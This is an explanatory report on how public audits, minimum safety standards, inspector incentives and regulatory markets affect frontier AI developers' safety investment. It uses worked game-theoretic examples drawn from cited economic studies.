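# Public Audits and Private Safety Investment at Frontier AI Developers

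## What audit intensity and private safety investment mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train a model, and often by revenue as well. A developer's *private safety investment* is the compute, staff and money it devotes to safety work such as research and testing, plus the time it holds back models that test badly. Each company largely decides for itself how much to invest. Governments have begun to set rules and send in auditors and inspectors, and *audit intensity* is the strictness of this outside checking. It is unclear how developers respond to stricter audits. They may invest more in safety, rely on the auditor and invest less, or shift their effort towards whatever the auditor checks.

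A government can set a *minimum standard*, a level of safety that the law requires regardless of what the firm would have chosen. It can also start from what the firm has promised. Many developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches them. A *compliance audit* checks whether the developer does what the law and its own framework require. An *adequacy assessment* judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. A company that follows its own undemanding framework will pass the compliance audit, and only an adequacy assessment would reveal the weakness. Public agencies can do this work themselves or leave it to an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that the government licenses or recognizes to assess AI developers.

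### What developers spend on safety

Much of a developer's safety investment is compute, meaning time on specialized chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides a fixed supply of chips among capability research (which produces stronger models), safety research and paying customers. In the baseline, capability research gets 50 percent of the chips, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent by taking chips only from capability research would therefore slow that research by about 5 percent at any given moment. If the chips come from customers instead, capability research is not delayed, but customers get less service.

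Gan assumes the 5 percent for a scenario and does not measure it. Anthropic's own figure for a sample week in July 2026, reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, was 6 percent of research and development compute alone. Pledges and proposals have been higher. As Gan recalls, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

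Developers also pay for evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things such as help with a cyberattack, and for security, especially against theft of the trained model. Both need skilled people whom the company could employ on something else. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers.

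Delay may be the most expensive part of safety investment, though no budget lists it. According to the same draft prospectus, new models drive customer usage and revenue, so a model held back for more testing earns nothing in the meantime. Companies sometimes accept this loss. Anthropic's public filing of October 2026 revealed that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, as described in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

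Safety investment is hard to separate from other spending. Work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts makes it safer and easier to sell, and some safety research speeds up capability research. A developer under pressure to show a larger safety budget could therefore produce part of the increase by relabeling other spending.

### Why they may spend too little

The standard economic argument is that the developer pays for safety, while much of the harm from a lack of it falls on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent. The harm falls on the victim and never enters the developer's accounts. The developer's incentive to invest in safety is weakest where harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source.

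Developers may still invest in some kinds of safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers notice frequent small failures and switch to competitors, so competition pushes developers to fix those failures. It gives them no such incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe that would hurt third parties. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and argues for compulsory insurance, but the distinction does not depend on that proposal.

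Rivals make the problem worse, because a developer that holds a model back gives competitors time to win its customers. Fortune (2026) attributes Anthropic's revision of its safety framework to this pressure. Under the revised framework, the company would no longer unilaterally hold off developing a model merely because it did not yet know how to make it safe. Rivals can also profit from a developer's safety spending. Basic safety research has high upfront costs and its results spread, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Businesses that build on a developer's model also benefit from its safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that the developer may underinvest because the fees it can negotiate do not cover the full value of that work to them.

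A court also cannot make a company pay more than its assets are worth, and lawyers call a company that owes more than this *judgment-proof*. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further damage costs the owners nothing, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect. In theory, limited assets can also make precaution cheaper, since money spent on it would otherwise go to claimants, but this matters little when the disaster is improbable.

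To see which AI developers are in this position, Trout considered whether each could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it, while several startups would plausibly go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money. Part of this is now out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the October 2026 filing, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion. But an AI catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion of damage. Trout puts the net assets of the four large companies in the hundreds of billions each, so a loss of several trillion dollars would exceed what any of them could pay.

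Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that limited assets are not the main distortion in the industry. The race for market share and the spread of research results to rivals seem to him to matter more. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. That is a guess about two people, but the reasoning behind it is sounder. The standard theory includes only a company's current assets and leaves out the future profits its owners hope for, which are enormous in this industry.

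The size of the shortfall in developers' safety spending is much harder to estimate. When the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out that January, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and the case for underinvestment rested on theory and on evidence from other fields. Trout points to a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. This is informed opinion that safety gets too little priority, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

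### The four parts of audit intensity

*Coverage* is the set of developers, models, activities and risks to which a public check applies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company, because even a true favorable finding about one product can mislead. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, special builds for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who looks only at the flagship chatbot will miss *internal deployment*, the developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. That auditor may also find excellent filters on the public product but never learn that the company guards the model's underlying files badly. A thief who copied those files could run the model without the filters.

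*Frequency* is how often the check takes place. Brundage and colleagues would base it on how quickly the thing being checked changes. They propose a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, an extra review after a training run, a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the live system's behavior, which can change from day to day. They would also let a certificate lapse when the conditions behind it no longer hold.

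*Depth* is how much auditors can examine and how much they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions through a software interface, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Capabilities that need skilled probing; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
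| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, samples of training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware supply |
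| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An auditor at AAL-1 can conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion covers only one system and soon goes out of date. At AAL-2 the auditor can add that her team reproduced the company's own capability tests and that staff followed the release procedure for this model, assuming the sample was typical and nobody was actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she can draw conclusions about the whole company, such as that no training run above an agreed size went undisclosed. At AAL-4 the conclusion should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat,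 and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both with much uncertainty. They advised holding all frontier AI to at least AAL-1 and moving the most advanced developers up to AAL-2 soon. Neither level can rule out deliberate deception. A higher level also does not make the standard stricter, so an AAL-4 audit against a lax safety framework would make it almost certain that the company follows that framework, but the framework would still be lax.

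Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These are tiny sums for a large developer. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express's report on its filing, and $1 million is about a hundredth of one percent of that. Any effect of audits on such a company's safety spending is therefore unlikely to come from the fee.

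*Consequence* is what happens after a bad finding, which can be a confidential letter to the board, publication of the finding, an order to fix the fault, a fine, or a ban on release. Two audits of equal depth can give a developer very different reasons to act, depending on which consequence it expects.

### Complements and substitutes

Public audits and private safety investment are *complements* when more auditing leads the developer to invest more in safety, and *substitutes* when it leads the developer to invest less. A small model, created for this report with invented numbers, illustrates what determines which case holds.

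Count all the faults in a new AI model as 1. The developer removes a share *s* of them at a cost of *ks*²/2, so that each further fault costs more to remove than the last. Auditors then find and correct a share *a* of the rest. The faults that nobody corrects amount to (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*), and the developer expects to lose *L* times that amount through lawsuits and lost customers. *L* is thus its expected private loss when *s* and *a* are both zero. For the faults that auditors find, *a*(1 − *s*), it pays a fine at the rate *F*. Its total cost is

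*ks*²/2 + *L*(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) + *Fa*(1 − *s*).

The developer keeps removing faults until the cost of going slightly further, *ks*, equals what it saves by doing so, *L*(1 − *a*) + *aF*. This gives

*s* = [*L*(1 − *a*) + *aF*]/*k*.

Coverage, frequency and depth all contribute to *a*, and consequence is *F*. An auditor who corrects a fault spares the developer the loss *L* that it would have caused, which weakens the developer's reason to look for the fault, while the fine *F* strengthens that reason. Each unit increase in *a* changes private investment *s* by (*F* − *L*)/*k*, so more auditing raises *s* only if *F* exceeds *L*.

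With *L* = 40 and *k* = 200 the results are as follows.

| Case | Share the developer removes, *s* | Its spending, *ks*²/2 | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits (*a* = 0) | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Audits with a large fine (*a* = 0.5, *F* = 100) | 0.35 | 12.25 | 0.325 |
| Audits with a small fine (*a* = 0.5, *F* = 10) | 0.125 | 1.56 | 0.4375 |

Private safety investment can fall without increasing risk. Under the small fine, the developer cuts its own spending by more than half, but the public still faces far fewer faults than before because the auditors remove more faults than the developer has stopped removing.

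Weak audits can, however, increase the share of faults that remain. If a developer has much more to lose (*L* = 120), and auditors catch a tenth of the faults it misses and impose no fine, the share of faults the developer catches itself drops from 0.60 to 0.54. The share remaining after the audit is 0.414, up from 0.40 without audits. This happens because the developer was already catching most of the faults and now catches fewer, and the auditors don't make up the difference.

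The reasons for underinvestment enter the model through *L*, which includes only the developer's own losses. Without audits, if the harm to everyone were 150 instead of 40, the developer would have to remove 0.75 of the faults to minimize the total cost to society, but it would still choose 0.20. Limited assets lower *L* further and also cap *F*, since a fine cannot exceed what the company has.

The model leaves out *offsetting*, a developer's use of added safety as a reason or means to take more risk elsewhere, for example by developing faster. Suppose a clean audit lets the company bring forward a more powerful AI system with more faults. In the case with the small fine, the initial stock of faults would have to grow by about 83 percent before the public was no safer than at the start.

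A minimum standard constrains *s* directly. If the law required a share of at least 0.30, and auditors could measure and enforce it, the developer under the small fine would have to raise its share from 0.125 to 0.30. The developer under the large fine already removes 0.35, so it would change nothing.

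## Minimum safety standards for model makers and the firms that build on them

In a theoretical model with a single company, a minimum standard either raises safety or changes nothing. But most AI products involve at least two companies. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. The developer decides how to train and test the model and which safeguards to build in, while the specialist decides how to check the product with clinicians and when a person must review its output. Each company's safety work affects how much is left for the other to do, so a standard for one can change what the other spends on safety. Under some conditions, the product ends up less safe than it would be with no standard.

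### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyze this situation as a game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. A regulator first announces a minimum standard, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither. The developer then brings the technology to a safety level *β*₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level *β*₁. The developer receives a share *δ* of the product's revenue, and the specialist receives the rest. If either firm stays out, both earn nothing. Penalties are strict enough that neither firm ignores its floor.

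In the simplest version safety is the only attribute, and each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*. The payoffs are

developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

Costs rise with the square of the work done, so each unit costs more than the last, and the specialist pays only for what it adds. These payoffs exclude harm to outsiders, the usual reason to expect underinvestment. The firms still invest less than would be best for them jointly, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only part of the revenue.

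The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Without a floor, it adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁) to whatever level it receives. If that leaves the product below the floor, it raises the product to the floor, provided it does not lose money by doing so. The developer anticipates this and picks the more profitable of two options. It can invest *δr*/(2*c*₀), as it would without any rule, or it can supply the minimum that meets its own floor and keeps the specialist in the market, and leave the rest to the specialist.

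Suppose the firms share revenue equally, *r* is 4 and both cost coefficients are 1. The developer's payoff is then 2*β*₁ − *β*₀² and the specialist's is 2*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)². Without rules, the developer supplies 1, the specialist adds 1, and final safety is 2. Each firm receives 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

Now the regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for the specialist alone. The product's safety is already 2, but the rule lowers it to 1.6 because the developer knows that the product will reach the floor without its help. If the developer supplies nothing, it saves its cost of 1 while its revenue falls only from 4 to 3.2, so its payoff rises from 3 to 3.2. The specialist must then do all the work at a cost of 2.56, which leaves it 0.64, still better than leaving the market.

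| Floors | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 on the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.4 on the specialist | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 on the developer | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 on the developer, 2.4 on the specialist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

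The stricter floor of 2.4 on the specialist raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit.

### When a floor backfires

In this example, any specialist floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. The loss is greatest just above 1.5, where the product loses a quarter of its safety. With a floor below 1.5, the developer does not change its behavior, because it would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop to the floor.

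Laufer and colleagues prove that a range of safety floors backfires in every one-attribute game with quadratic costs in which both firms receive some of the revenue and the rule targets only the specialist. A floor backfires if it is below the unregulated level of safety and the developer earns more by letting the specialist barely comply than it earned without the rule. The range is narrower when the developer's share of revenue is small. If the developer received 10 percent of revenue in the example, only floors between 1.9 and 2 would backfire, and safety would fall by at most 5 percent.

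The result also depends heavily on the example's fixed revenue split. Suppose the firms could agree on a new split after learning of the 1.6 floor. With 39 percent of the revenue, the developer would earn 2.51 by investing 0.78 and 2.50 by investing nothing, so it would invest, and final safety would return to 2. Together the firms would earn 5.90 instead of 3.84. But the developer would earn less than with half the revenue and no investment, so the specialist would need some bargaining power or would have to compensate the developer.

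A new split does not always stop a floor from reducing safety. In the first version of the paper, the firms bargain over their shares once they know the floors. With *r* and both cost coefficients equal to 1, unregulated safety is 0.5, and a floor of 0.49 still lowers it to 0.49. This counts as backfiring by the paper's definition, though the loss is only 2 percent. Laufer and colleagues also report backfiring in simulations with several standard bargaining rules.

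In the fuller version of the game, each firm chooses how much to improve performance and how much to improve safety, and the floors apply only to safety. Work on one attribute can make work on the other cheaper or more expensive. In their June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, some floor backfires in every game where the firms would invest something in both attributes without regulation. The proof holds when the two kinds of work are independent, when they help each other, and, up to a limit, when they interfere.

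Safety floors can backfire even when both firms face them, if the developer's floor is too low. In the one-attribute example, floors of 0.3 on the developer and 1.7 on the specialist would reduce final safety to 1.7. Floors never backfire when only the developer faces one.

For the first version, Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 two-attribute games with different floors and revenue shares. Safety fell where the specialist's floor was just below the unregulated level and the developer's was much weaker. The firms' combined payoff was highest with floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist. For the revision, they split revenue equally and tried 105,651 pairs of floors. They again found one region where safety fell and another where both firms gained, as well as floors that drove firms out of the market. These sweeps show that backfiring does not depend on one carefully chosen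 pair of floors, but they cannot show how common it is in real markets because the cost and revenue figures are round numbers not based on data.

In a related set of calculations, when only the specialist had to meet a minimum safety standard, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist. A rule meant to make applications safer could therefore move a developer's money from safety to capability. The developer might start by cutting back on third-party safety audits, an example from PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*.

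The model isolates one mechanism, how one firm responds to a constraint on another. Its results are not evidence that a particular statute has backfired. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East in July 2026, Laufer wrote that the model "is not a measure of any existing law" and does not establish whether policymakers should use audits, liability, taxes or something else.

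### Floors as a commitment device

In the last row of the table, each firm adds 1.2 units of safety, spends 1.44, receives 4.8 and keeps 3.36. Both earn more than they would without regulation, even though a floor only removes options and they were already free to invest these amounts.

Neither firm could rely on the other to keep a promise. Suppose both had promised to add 1.2. Once the developer had done so, the specialist would earn 3.36 by keeping its promise and 3.4 by adding only 1. It would break the promise, leaving the developer with 2.96, less than the 3 it had at the start. A developer that expects this does not raise its investment. Minimum standards for both firms make the promise enforceable, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

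The proof that this works covers any revenue split that gives both firms a share, as long as the floors are only slightly above what the firms would do anyway. In the example, the floors can be much higher. Floors of 2 and 4 would double final safety and raise each firm's earnings from 3 to 4, the best they can do together. Even with floors of 3 and 6, each firm would earn as much as it does without regulation.

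Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. If so, we would expect developers to favor rules that bind their business customers as well as themselves. It would not explain support for a rule that binds only specialists, which lets the developer profit at their expense.

### A supply chain in which weak rules do no harm

Tsoy models a similar supply chain and finds that minimum standards do not backfire. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency, not the developer, suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty.

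The developer invests in safety training first. Each agency then negotiates an access fee with the developer, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. Tsoy measures safety by the number of training examples and assumes that the accident rate falls as a power of that number, a pattern called a neural scaling law. The developer's examples suit each agency's needs less well than the agency's own, but they benefit all the agencies.

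Each agency adds its own examples to the developer's until total safety reaches the agency's target, the point at which another example would cost as much as it saves. Suppose there are 20 agencies, each with a target of 100. The developer's examples cost 1 each, and their total contribution to safety is the square root of their number, so 2,500 of them contribute 50. An agency's own examples cost 10 each and contribute 1 each. The developer recovers half of what its work saves the agencies through higher fees.

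| Developer's examples | Final safety | Developer's cost | Cost to all agencies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (its own choice) | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| 4,900 | 100 | 4,900 | 6,000 | 10,900 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 14,400 | 0 | 14,400 |

The industry would reach a safety level of 100 at the lowest total cost if the developer supplied 10,000 examples, but on its own the developer stops at 2,500. Supplying 4,900 would cost the developer another 2,400 and save the agencies 4,000, but the developer would recover only 2,000 of that saving in fees. The agencies would gladly pay more as a group, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the benefit to the others.

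An audit that requires a minimum amount of upstream safety training moves the developer further down the table. Tsoy finds that such a requirement never reduces total safety but may not increase it. Up to 10,000 examples, the developer does more, the agencies do correspondingly less, and the product is exactly as safe as before. This lowers the total cost, but the developer does not share in the saving because its profit falls with every step beyond 2,500. Only a requirement above 10,000 makes the product safer, and a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy notes that a public subsidy for the developer's safety work could also correct the underinvestment.

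Floors on the agencies work differently. A floor below 100 changes nothing, because the agencies exceed it anyway. With a floor of 120, the developer would still supply 2,500 examples and each agency would add 70 instead of 50. Tsoy shows that a downstream floor never makes the developer invest less. But it raises the agencies' costs, and if it is too strict they may stop using the model.

### Why the two models disagree

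Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic cost curves, its treatment of bargaining and its lack of competition between downstream firms. These three features do not seem equally important.

The cost curves determine how a specialist responds when the developer does less on safety. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever level it receives, so final safety falls until it reaches the floor. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firms make up the difference and return to their target, so a weak floor has no effect.

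Bargaining determines whether the developer gets paid for making compliance easier. Under a fixed revenue share, the developer doesn't, because once the floor sets the final level of safety, it also sets the revenue, and further work by the developer only saves the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the developer has invested, and a model that needs less additional safety work is worth more to them and earns a higher fee.

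Changing only the method of payment in the earlier worked example stops the floor from backfiring. The specialist now keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee. They negotiate the fee after the developer has done its work, and it splits the gain from the deal equally. Without a floor, the developer supplies 1, the specialist adds 2, and final safety is 3. No floor below 3 changes this, because a developer that supplied less would receive a lower fee. The example still has quadratic costs and a single specialist with no competitors.

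Competition matters more for how much the firms invest. In Tsoy's model, it generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, since a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. But it also lowers their profits, leaving less money to invest, so its overall effect on investment can be positive or negative. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) finds a similar ambiguity in a model of product quality with one provider and two competing downstream firms. Stronger price competition can leave those firms with too little to gain from improving the product.

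It would therefore help to know how developers charge their business customers. Qian and colleagues describe fees based on how much data a firm uses to adapt the model and how much it then uses the adapted model. These fees are not a share of the customer's revenue, and they don't rise when the developer makes compliance cheaper unless the two sides negotiate the rate. A large customer may be able to negotiate, while a small one probably takes the listed price. Weak rules for applications seem most likely to backfire where the developer cannot charge more for a safer model and the specialist would not make up the missing safety work on its own.

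Both models also assume that the law works as written. Laufer and colleagues rely on strict penalties, and Tsoy assumes that audits with sufficiently large fines enforce the rules perfectly. In practice, inspectors miss violations and have incentives of their own. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which more training data can make steadily rarer. The reassuring result about weak rules therefore does not extend to the frontier AI dangers that concern governments most.

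### Which firm to regulate

A common rule of thumb is to regulate whoever can best prevent the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide to the actors in the AI industry from chip manufacturers to end users, treats this as a core principle. Policymakers are likely to be more effective the more precisely they can identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For medical software, this rule seems to favor regulating the specialist firm, which knows the clinic and its patients.

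Laufer thinks that looking for a single best actor is a mistake. He compares it to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that each restaurant will do a final inspection. He would instead ask what the product needs from each company, and how a rule for one would change the behavior of the others. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends that policymakers use constraints across the wider ecosystem when they govern general-purpose AI.

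The two approaches are compatible if the regulator first identifies who can do which part of the work and then checks how each firm would respond to a rule for the other. In both models, a floor on the developer alone never lowers final safety, though in Tsoy's model it may only move costs from one firm to another. A floor on specialists alone is riskier because it must be strict enough to avoid lowering safety, and the regulator cannot observe how safe the product would have been without the rule.

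A floor can also become too weak over time. In the worked example, a floor of 2.4 on the specialist raises safety when *r* is 4. If customers valued safety more and *r* rose to 5, the firms would reach 2.5 without regulation, and the same floor would lower safety to 2.4. A regulator that sets standards only for applications would have to keep raising them to stay above the safety level firms would reach on their own. A sufficiently demanding standard for the developer reduces the harm from an outdated floor, since it limits how far the developer can cut back on safety.

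Liability law does not easily avoid this choice. In Tsoy's analysis, dividing existing accident liability between the developer and the downstream firms leaves safety investment and profits unchanged, because the developer passes its share on through higher access fees. Adding new liability can raise investment, but it also makes the whole chain less profitable, and investment may fall if safety work can do little to reduce the added costs.

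Specialists cannot protect against some dangers that the developer neglects. A hospital software company can test summaries of clinical notes, but it cannot prevent the model from being stolen from the developer's servers. When a developer uses a new model only inside its own company, there is no specialist, so a rule for downstream applications applies to no one.

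## How an inspector's own incentives change the effect of audits

The models so far treat inspection as fixed, with auditors catching a set share of faults or the law working as written. But real inspectors decide how hard to look. Looking takes time and money, and an inspector who expects to find nothing has little reason to look hard. A change in the rules therefore affects the inspector as well as the developer, and the inspector's reaction can cancel the benefit of a larger fine.

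### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with a two-player inspection game. A firm chooses whether to follow a safety rule, and at the same time an inspector chooses whether to check. Violating the rule saves the firm *c*, but it pays a fine *F* if caught. Checking costs the inspector *k*, and catching a violation earns her *D*, which could be a bonus, a promotion or public credit. Assume that a check always finds a violation if there is one, and that *F* is larger than *c* and *D* larger than *k*.

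If the inspector always looked, the firm would comply, and she would be wasting *k*. If she never looked, the firm would violate, and she would want to start looking. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. Let *p* be the probability that she looks and *q* the probability that the firm violates. Then

firm's expected gain from violating: *c* − *pF*

inspector's expected gain from looking: *qD* − *k*.

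If either gain were above or below zero, that player would have a clear best choice and would stop being unpredictable. Both must therefore equal zero, which gives

*p* = *c*/*F* and *q* = *k*/*D*.

The violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, and the inspection rate depends only on the firm's. The table starts from *c* = 10, *F* = 100, *k* = 1 and *D* = 20 and changes one number at a time.

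| Case | Inspection probability | Violation probability | Violations that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Fine doubled | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Firm's saving doubled | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Inspector's reward doubled | 10% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Cost of looking doubled | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Doubling the fine halves inspections and leaves violations at 5 percent. If the larger fine led the firm to violate less, the inspector would find fewer violations and inspect less often, until the firm was as tempted as before. With fewer inspections, slightly more violations go undetected. In the single-company model at the start, a larger fine always raised private safety investment, but only because the auditors' effort was fixed. Here it lowers inspection costs without improving safety.

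A binding commitment to inspect changes this. Suppose the inspector must look 11 percent of the time, whatever she expects to find, and the firm knows it. A violation now saves the firm 10 and costs it 11 in expected fines, so it complies. Doubling the fine is useful again, because inspecting just over 5 percent of the time would then be enough to deter violations.

The inspector would not choose this arrangement. She pays for inspections that never catch anyone, so her own payoff is a loss of 0.11 per firm, whereas in the original game she broke even. Once the firm complied, she would want to stop inspecting. Something outside her control has to hold her to the plan, such as a statute that fixes audit dates or a lottery that picks the firms.

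A fixed date guarantees that an auditor arrives, but she may still do shallow work. If an audit finds a violation with probability *d*, the firm complies only when *dF* exceeds *c*. With the starting values, a yearly audit that finds 5 percent of violations would satisfy the statute without making any firm comply. The government therefore also has to give auditors a reason to search thoroughly, which is difficult when they are private, profit-seeking companies.

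### Regulatory markets

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a system of AI regulation called regulatory markets. As Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) describe it in *Both Eyes Open*, the government sets the results that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to see that they do. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator and follow its requirements, and the regulators compete for the companies' business. These regulators resemble independent verification organizations but could have wider powers, such as fining a company or revoking its license.

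The hope is that competition will push the regulators to invent better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems, faster than a government could by writing detailed rules. But it could also push them to compete by being lenient, or to save money by checking very little. Bova and colleagues use a mathematical model to study which government payments would prevent such minimal checking, and whether better checking would change what AI companies do.

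### The race between companies

In the model, two companies compete to be first with a powerful AI system. A company that skips safety work moves faster but may cause a disaster that destroys its prize. A high-quality regulator detects and slows down some unsafe companies, while a low-quality regulator detects none. The companies know which kind of regulator they face before they decide how safely to work.

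In the main worked example, the prize is worth 100 for each unit of time that safe development takes, and safety work costs 1. A company that skips safety work is 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. A high-quality regulator detects 60 percent of unsafe companies and slows those it detects to half the speed of a safe company. These settings imply roughly the following average payoffs.

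| Company's choice | Low-quality regulator, rival safe | Low-quality regulator, rival unsafe | High-quality regulator, rival safe | High-quality regulator, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 19 |

Under a low-quality regulator, each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Each ends up with 30, but would have had 49 if both had worked safely. A high-quality regulator makes safety the better choice in every case, and detecting a little over 40 percent of violations would be enough to do this. The penalty is lost time rather than money.

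Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the range of conditions where companies race unsafely even though they would be better off as a group if they didn't. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks between about 33 and 78 percent. In the model, companies choose safety without a regulator when the risk is above that range, and speed is worth the risk when it is below.

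### Bounty pay and vigilant pay

High-quality checking needs better tools and people. In the model, a high-quality regulator makes a profit of −1 and a low-quality one makes 0, and the government cannot directly tell them apart. Paying both the same amount would not help, because the low-quality regulator would still earn more.

The government could instead pay a *bounty* for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. This looks efficient because the public pays only for results. The alternative is *vigilant* pay, which every regulator receives but must return if it fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' profits are as follows.

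| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row, the dilemma zone, matters most. There, companies learn to work safely when a high-quality regulator watches them and to cut corners otherwise. A regulator on bounty pay that improves its methods therefore catches nobody and loses its investment. A larger bounty does not solve this, because the regulator still has no violators to report. It goes back to cheap checking, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

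Under vigilant pay the high-quality regulator keeps its money when companies behave well, and the low-quality one loses it when they don't. If *g* is the payment, *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ are the profits of a high- and a low-quality regulator before it, and *p*ₗ is the low-quality regulator's detection rate, high quality pays when

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ)/(1 − *p*ₗ²).

The detection rate is squared because two companies race and the regulator must catch both to keep its pay. If the low-quality regulator caught no violators (*p*ₗ = 0), the payment would only have to exceed the profit gap of 1. If it caught half of them, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because the regulator would lose its pay less often.

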